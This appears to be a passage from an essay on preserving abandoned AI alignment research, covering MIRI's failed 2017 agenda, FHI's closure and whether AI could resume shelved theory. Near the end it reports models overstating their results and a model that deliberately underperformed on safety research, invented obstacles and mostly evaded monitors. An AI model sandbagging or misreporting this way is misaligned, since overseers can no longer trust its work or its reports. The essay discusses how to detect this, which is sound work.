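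In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He gave several reasons:

- A good theory of optimization might also help developers build more powerful AI, much as probability theory had helped them develop machine learning.
- Researchers shied away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.
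- Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from them.

Soares also listed the drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, get less feedback, help outside researchers less, and have to work at keeping secrets. His list did not include what would happen to the ideas if the research failed.

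### A failure without a known cause

In December 2020, MIRI published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some explored new directions, and some tried to rescue the old one. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors.

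Compared with the sponsors in the escalation experiments, MIRI's leaders stopped quickly. They had designed the research themselves and praised it in public, and their largest funder had just increased its support. They could easily have continued for several more years.

But Soares did not know why the project had failed. He named three possible causes, and anyone who tried again would need to respond to each one differently.

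| Possible cause | What another team should do | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI carried out the work badly | Try the same theory again | The designs, the code and the mistakes |
| The problem is very hard | Wait for better tools or allow more time | Where each attempt got stuck |
| The theory is wrong | Drop it | The argument or experiment that exposed the flaw |

MIRI published little of this work, so outsiders cannot look for the evidence themselves. They know that a capable group tried for about three years to replace gradient descent and gave up, but not which replacements it tried.

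An invented example shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose the three causes are equally likely, and a second attempt would cost 10 units and return 100 if it succeeded. Its chance of success would be 20% if MIRI's execution was at fault, 5% if the problem was very hard, and zero if the theory was wrong. Without a record, a funder should expect a return of about 8.3 units, less than the cost, and refuse. With a record that identified the cause, the funder would pay for a second attempt only if execution was at fault, with an expected gain of 10 units. Since that happens a third of the time, the record is worth about 3.3 units, a third of the cost of a second attempt.

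A closing report would have cost much less than the research. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and the 2017 agenda had been its largest focus for several years. If the agenda took half of the budget, it cost about $3.7 million that year. Paying two researchers an assumed $200,000 a year each to work on the report for three months would have cost $100,000, less than 3% of the agenda's cost for the year. MIRI could reply that it had less time to spare than money.

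MIRI's fear of helping AI developers is a more serious objection to a public report. But MIRI mainly feared publishing a theory that worked, and a failed one is less likely to be dangerous. Soares had also mentioned that MIRI could share particular findings with other closed safety groups. MIRI could have given one of them a confidential report, and may have done so.

Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets. His impression was that this slowed the research significantly, though he said some people at MIRI disagreed. They had always assumed that "something would happen" if they found a good enough idea, but Demski never knew what that would be.

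### The deadline argument

Soares gave slow progress as part of the reason for stopping. He argued that alignment researchers need results before someone builds advanced AI, so they should give up a project that is moving too slowly for one that might be ready in time.

Suppose one project needs ten more years and would then have a 30% chance of success, while another needs three years and has a 10% chance. Without a deadline, the slow project is three times as likely to succeed. But if researchers have a 20% chance of getting at least ten years and a 70% chance of getting at least three, the slow project has a 6% chance of succeeding in time and the fast one has a 7% chance. If both teams are the same size, the fast project also costs less than a third as much.

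The argument depends on having something faster to switch to, and MIRI had nothing like that in 2020. It was pessimistic about most of the alternatives it had seen, so its leaders began looking for a better plan. They eventually chose policy and communications. By 2024 MIRI was telling governments and the public that the world urgently needed to shut down frontier AI development.

That choice partly undermines the deadline argument, because a successful shutdown would give slow theory more time. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a reader asked why MIRI would not sponsor research that people would need during a pause. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought the work did more good than harm. The leaders' reason concerns the theory's prospects and has little to do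 with a deadline.

Suppose governments have a 10% chance of agreeing on a long halt. A slow theory has an 80% chance of being ready in time if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Its overall chance is 12.5%, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the cases with a halt. A funder who accepts numbers like these should pay to keep the theory usable but has little reason to hurry it.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

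In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, lead author on "Logical Induction", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but had come to doubt that its work would produce significant results in time.

MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or making the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity handles donations for a project. Donors who believed in the theory could then have funded it without using the rest of MIRI's money. MIRI wrote only that parting ways "made the most sense".

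One commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready for a time when AI could speed it up. After talking with the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than in one that had lost hope in their work. However, they did not have their own organisation yet.

On 8 August, Demski said he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and then he had to apply for grants and look for jobs. He set up a page for monthly donations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly the same research.

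Neither Demski's post nor MIRI's notice mentions an exit grant. A year's salary, guaranteed at the start of the discussions, might have let him spend much more of 2024 on research. A year's salary for a team of a few people would also have been a small expense compared with MIRI's yearly budget.

### Where the theory is now

Demski still works mainly on tiling. He wants to know when an AI that can modify itself would keep the properties that make it safe, and when people would be justified in trusting an AI. In January 2026 he reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski 2026) that he had obtained funding for 2025 and 2026 and was seeking more for 2027.

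He had also published two papers. In the earlier one, an agent can modify itself only through a special class of actions whose effects are known with certainty. In the later one, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which Demski called an incremental improvement. Two of the four people he mentored in 2025 became co-authors of the earlier paper, so the agenda has gained a few people since it left MIRI.

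Preserving the work has been harder than continuing it. Demski recorded most of his project's meetings so that others could learn the agenda. But he disliked listening to himself and found the videos hard to edit, so by January only two were online. A funder could have solved this by paying an editor for a few weeks.

The wider group is small but active. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 places. Supporters also set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but they received relatively little, and the researchers mostly had to apply for grants separately.

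In 2026 AFFINE ran a month-long seminar for 30 participants (*AFFINE*, 2026). The mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda. Participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10, though this is a better measure of their enthusiasm than of progress on the theory. AFFINE has scheduled another seminar for January and hopes to add a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub.

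The agenda therefore continued after MIRI decided to end the team. Newcomers could join because the papers were public, and several of the people who understood the papers best kept working on the agenda. It still depends on short grants to individuals, so it could shrink quickly if a few of those researchers took other jobs.

### How the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding. Its researchers studied large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction and the dangers of advanced AI. It had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic.

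Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blames the institute's closure on a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute did not close for lack of results or money. Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of this remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

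Sandberg had worked at the institute almost from the beginning, so his account is partial, as he admits. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* adds criticism of both sides. A former staff member told others that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes that the institute put too little effort into those relations. The university gave Ough only the general statement it had already released.

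A funder can therefore lose an agenda it still wants to support, because a grant cannot protect a team from its host. The institute's AI governance group, its largest team, avoided this by leaving in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other topics had also moved elsewhere, since the institute had always tried to start new fields and then hand them over.

Sandberg's report runs to about 90 pages and covers what the institute studied and found, how it grew, what it did well and where it failed. It also includes advice for anyone who wants to start something similar. He estimates that the institute extended the contracts of only about 30% of the people it hired, which allowed it to take chances on unusual candidates. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) also deposited a copy in the university's research archive four days before the closure, a sensible precaution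 because it had been unable to update its own website since 2022.

The report preserves the institute's history better than its unfinished research. Under "Where we failed", Sandberg discusses university politics, poor communication and an informal structure that did not suit a larger staff. These lessons are useful to someone founding an institute, but a researcher continuing one of the Future of Humanity Institute's projects would also need to know which lines of argument its members had tried and abandoned.

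### Ways to preserve an agenda

Funders and research teams have used several methods to keep ideas alive after the main funding ends.

| Method | Example | Known cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing report | Sandberg's report on the Future of Humanity Institute | No published figure | May cover the organisation better than the research |
| Published negative result | Google DeepMind's study of sparse autoencoders | No published figure | Covers one method, not the whole agenda |
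| List of open problems | MIRI's 2014 agenda, which included tiling | No published figure | Readers may not see why the problems matter |
| Exit grant | Howard Hughes phase-out funding | Two years of support per scientist | Produces no record unless the funder asks for one |
| Small continuing core | CIFAR's neural network programme | A few hundred thousand dollars a year | Members need salaries from elsewhere |
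| New host | Centre for the Governance of AI | No published figure | Needs a host or donors willing to take over |

Preservation costs are harder to find than examples of preservation, partly because most of the cost is staff time. A funder could ask for this cost as a separate line in the final budget.

Proofs and failed experiments can survive on paper for decades, but much of a theory team's skill lies in judging which problem to try next, and that judgment stays with the team's members. Soares wrote that the Agent Foundations agenda had required new staff to match the team's research taste extremely closely. A member of the Future of Humanity Institute told Sandberg that nobody could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because it had depended on rare people and their intellectual culture.

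For a small theory agenda, an exit grant with a required report is probably the best thing to fund first, because the researchers still remember what they tried. A funder can require the report in the contract, as ARIA does when it gives individual grantees 18 months to report publicly. An annual meeting and part-time pay for one or two researchers would then keep someone available to explain the report. A full-time team at a new host preserves more, but the funder or its successor is then still largely paying for the agenda.

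### Whether AI could resume shelved theory

A good record would be more valuable if AI could continue the work cheaply. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. He guided the approach at first, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's refutation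 came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm of the company's refutation without human input.

Decades without a solution therefore no longer imply that a mathematical problem will stay unsolved. Parts of alignment theory resemble these problems. Someone could ask a model to prove a tiling theorem under weaker assumptions, or to find a logical inductor with better bounds on how long it takes to learn. A computer could check the answer if the researchers had stated the question precisely.

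Alignment theorists already use AI in this way. In AFFINE's account of its seminar, Demski says a recent Claude model passed "some sort of tipping point" for him because he could now keep making progress with it. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a study of how a person's present and future selves can work against each other, acknowledges substantial AI help with its mathematics.

But the Riemann hypothesis came with an exact statement that mathematicians had agreed on for more than a century. Agent Foundations researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to state their problems. AFFINE expects AI to remain better at solving problems within an established framework than at finding a new one, so it wants to train people to find new frameworks. AFFINE runs that training and so has an interest in promoting this view, but some independent evidence supports it.

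Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that, after thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. The task was closer to what MIRI attempted in 2017 than resolving a famous conjecture would be, because the models had to think of a new method as well as make it work.

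Two newer models did better in Epoch's test, though neither fully solved the task. They already had information about the human method, so part of their improvement may have come from having a written account of it. The test cannot separate this effect from the effect of their being newer models. Because models have improved so quickly at mathematics, the test is also weak evidence about what they will be able to do in a year.

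Another problem is that a model may not try its best. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles in some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it was capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

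If a model with this tendency failed to revive an alignment agenda, a funder could not tell whether the theory was bad or the model had held back. A proof checker would catch a false proof, but not a model that gave up too soon. The funder could give the model each problem twice, once with its connection to AI safety explained and once as plain mathematics. It could also include some problems that the team had solved but never published. If the model failed those solved problems too, its failure on the open ones would be only weak evidence against the agenda.

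AI will probably make it cheap to retry shelved problems before it can solve them cheaply. A funder could spend a few thousand dollars on a new attempt whenever a much better model appears. This already looks worthwhile for precise conjectures. Vaguer questions require someone to judge whether a proposed definition captures the right idea, and few people can do that. If they have all left the field, the funder may receive hundreds of pages that nobody can assess. This is another reason to keep one or two researchers involved.

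### What the record should contain

A newcomer and a machine would need much the same information to resume an agenda:

1. **The purpose.** The team explains what someone could do with a solution. A newcomer can then notice when a formal problem no longer serves its purpose.
2. **The definitions, including rejected ones.** For each, the team gives the example that made it change its mind. In Demski's case, the record would explain why he stopped treating self-modification as a separate class of actions.
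3. **The status of every result.** The team separates what it proved from what it only believes. It supplies proofs that a computer can check where this is practical.
4. **The failed attempts.** The team describes where each one stopped, how much effort it received, and whether the team blames execution, difficulty or the theory. If members disagree, each gives a separate account.
5. **The next steps.** The team lists what it would have tried with another year, in order, and what result would have made it give up.
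6. **Test cases.** The team collects examples that a correct theory must handle. It keeps some of them private, so that a model cannot adjust its answer to fit them all.
7. **The withheld material.** The team says what it has left out, who holds it and under what conditions someone else may see it.

Before making the last payment, a funder could test the record by giving it to a mathematician who has never met the team. If the mathematician cannot restate the main problem and reproduce one failed attempt within a week or two, the team should fill the gaps while its members are still available.

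The Agent Foundations agenda already meets several of these requirements, since it has public definitions and proofs, and people who can explain them. For the 2017 agenda, outsiders have little more than a stated purpose and an outline of its themes. If MIRI kept its notes and code, it could still use an open-weight model on its own computers to investigate where the project went wrong, without publishing anything. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading ones, and no outside company would have to see the material. Even if the model could not rescue the research, it might help Soares decide which of his three explanations was right.
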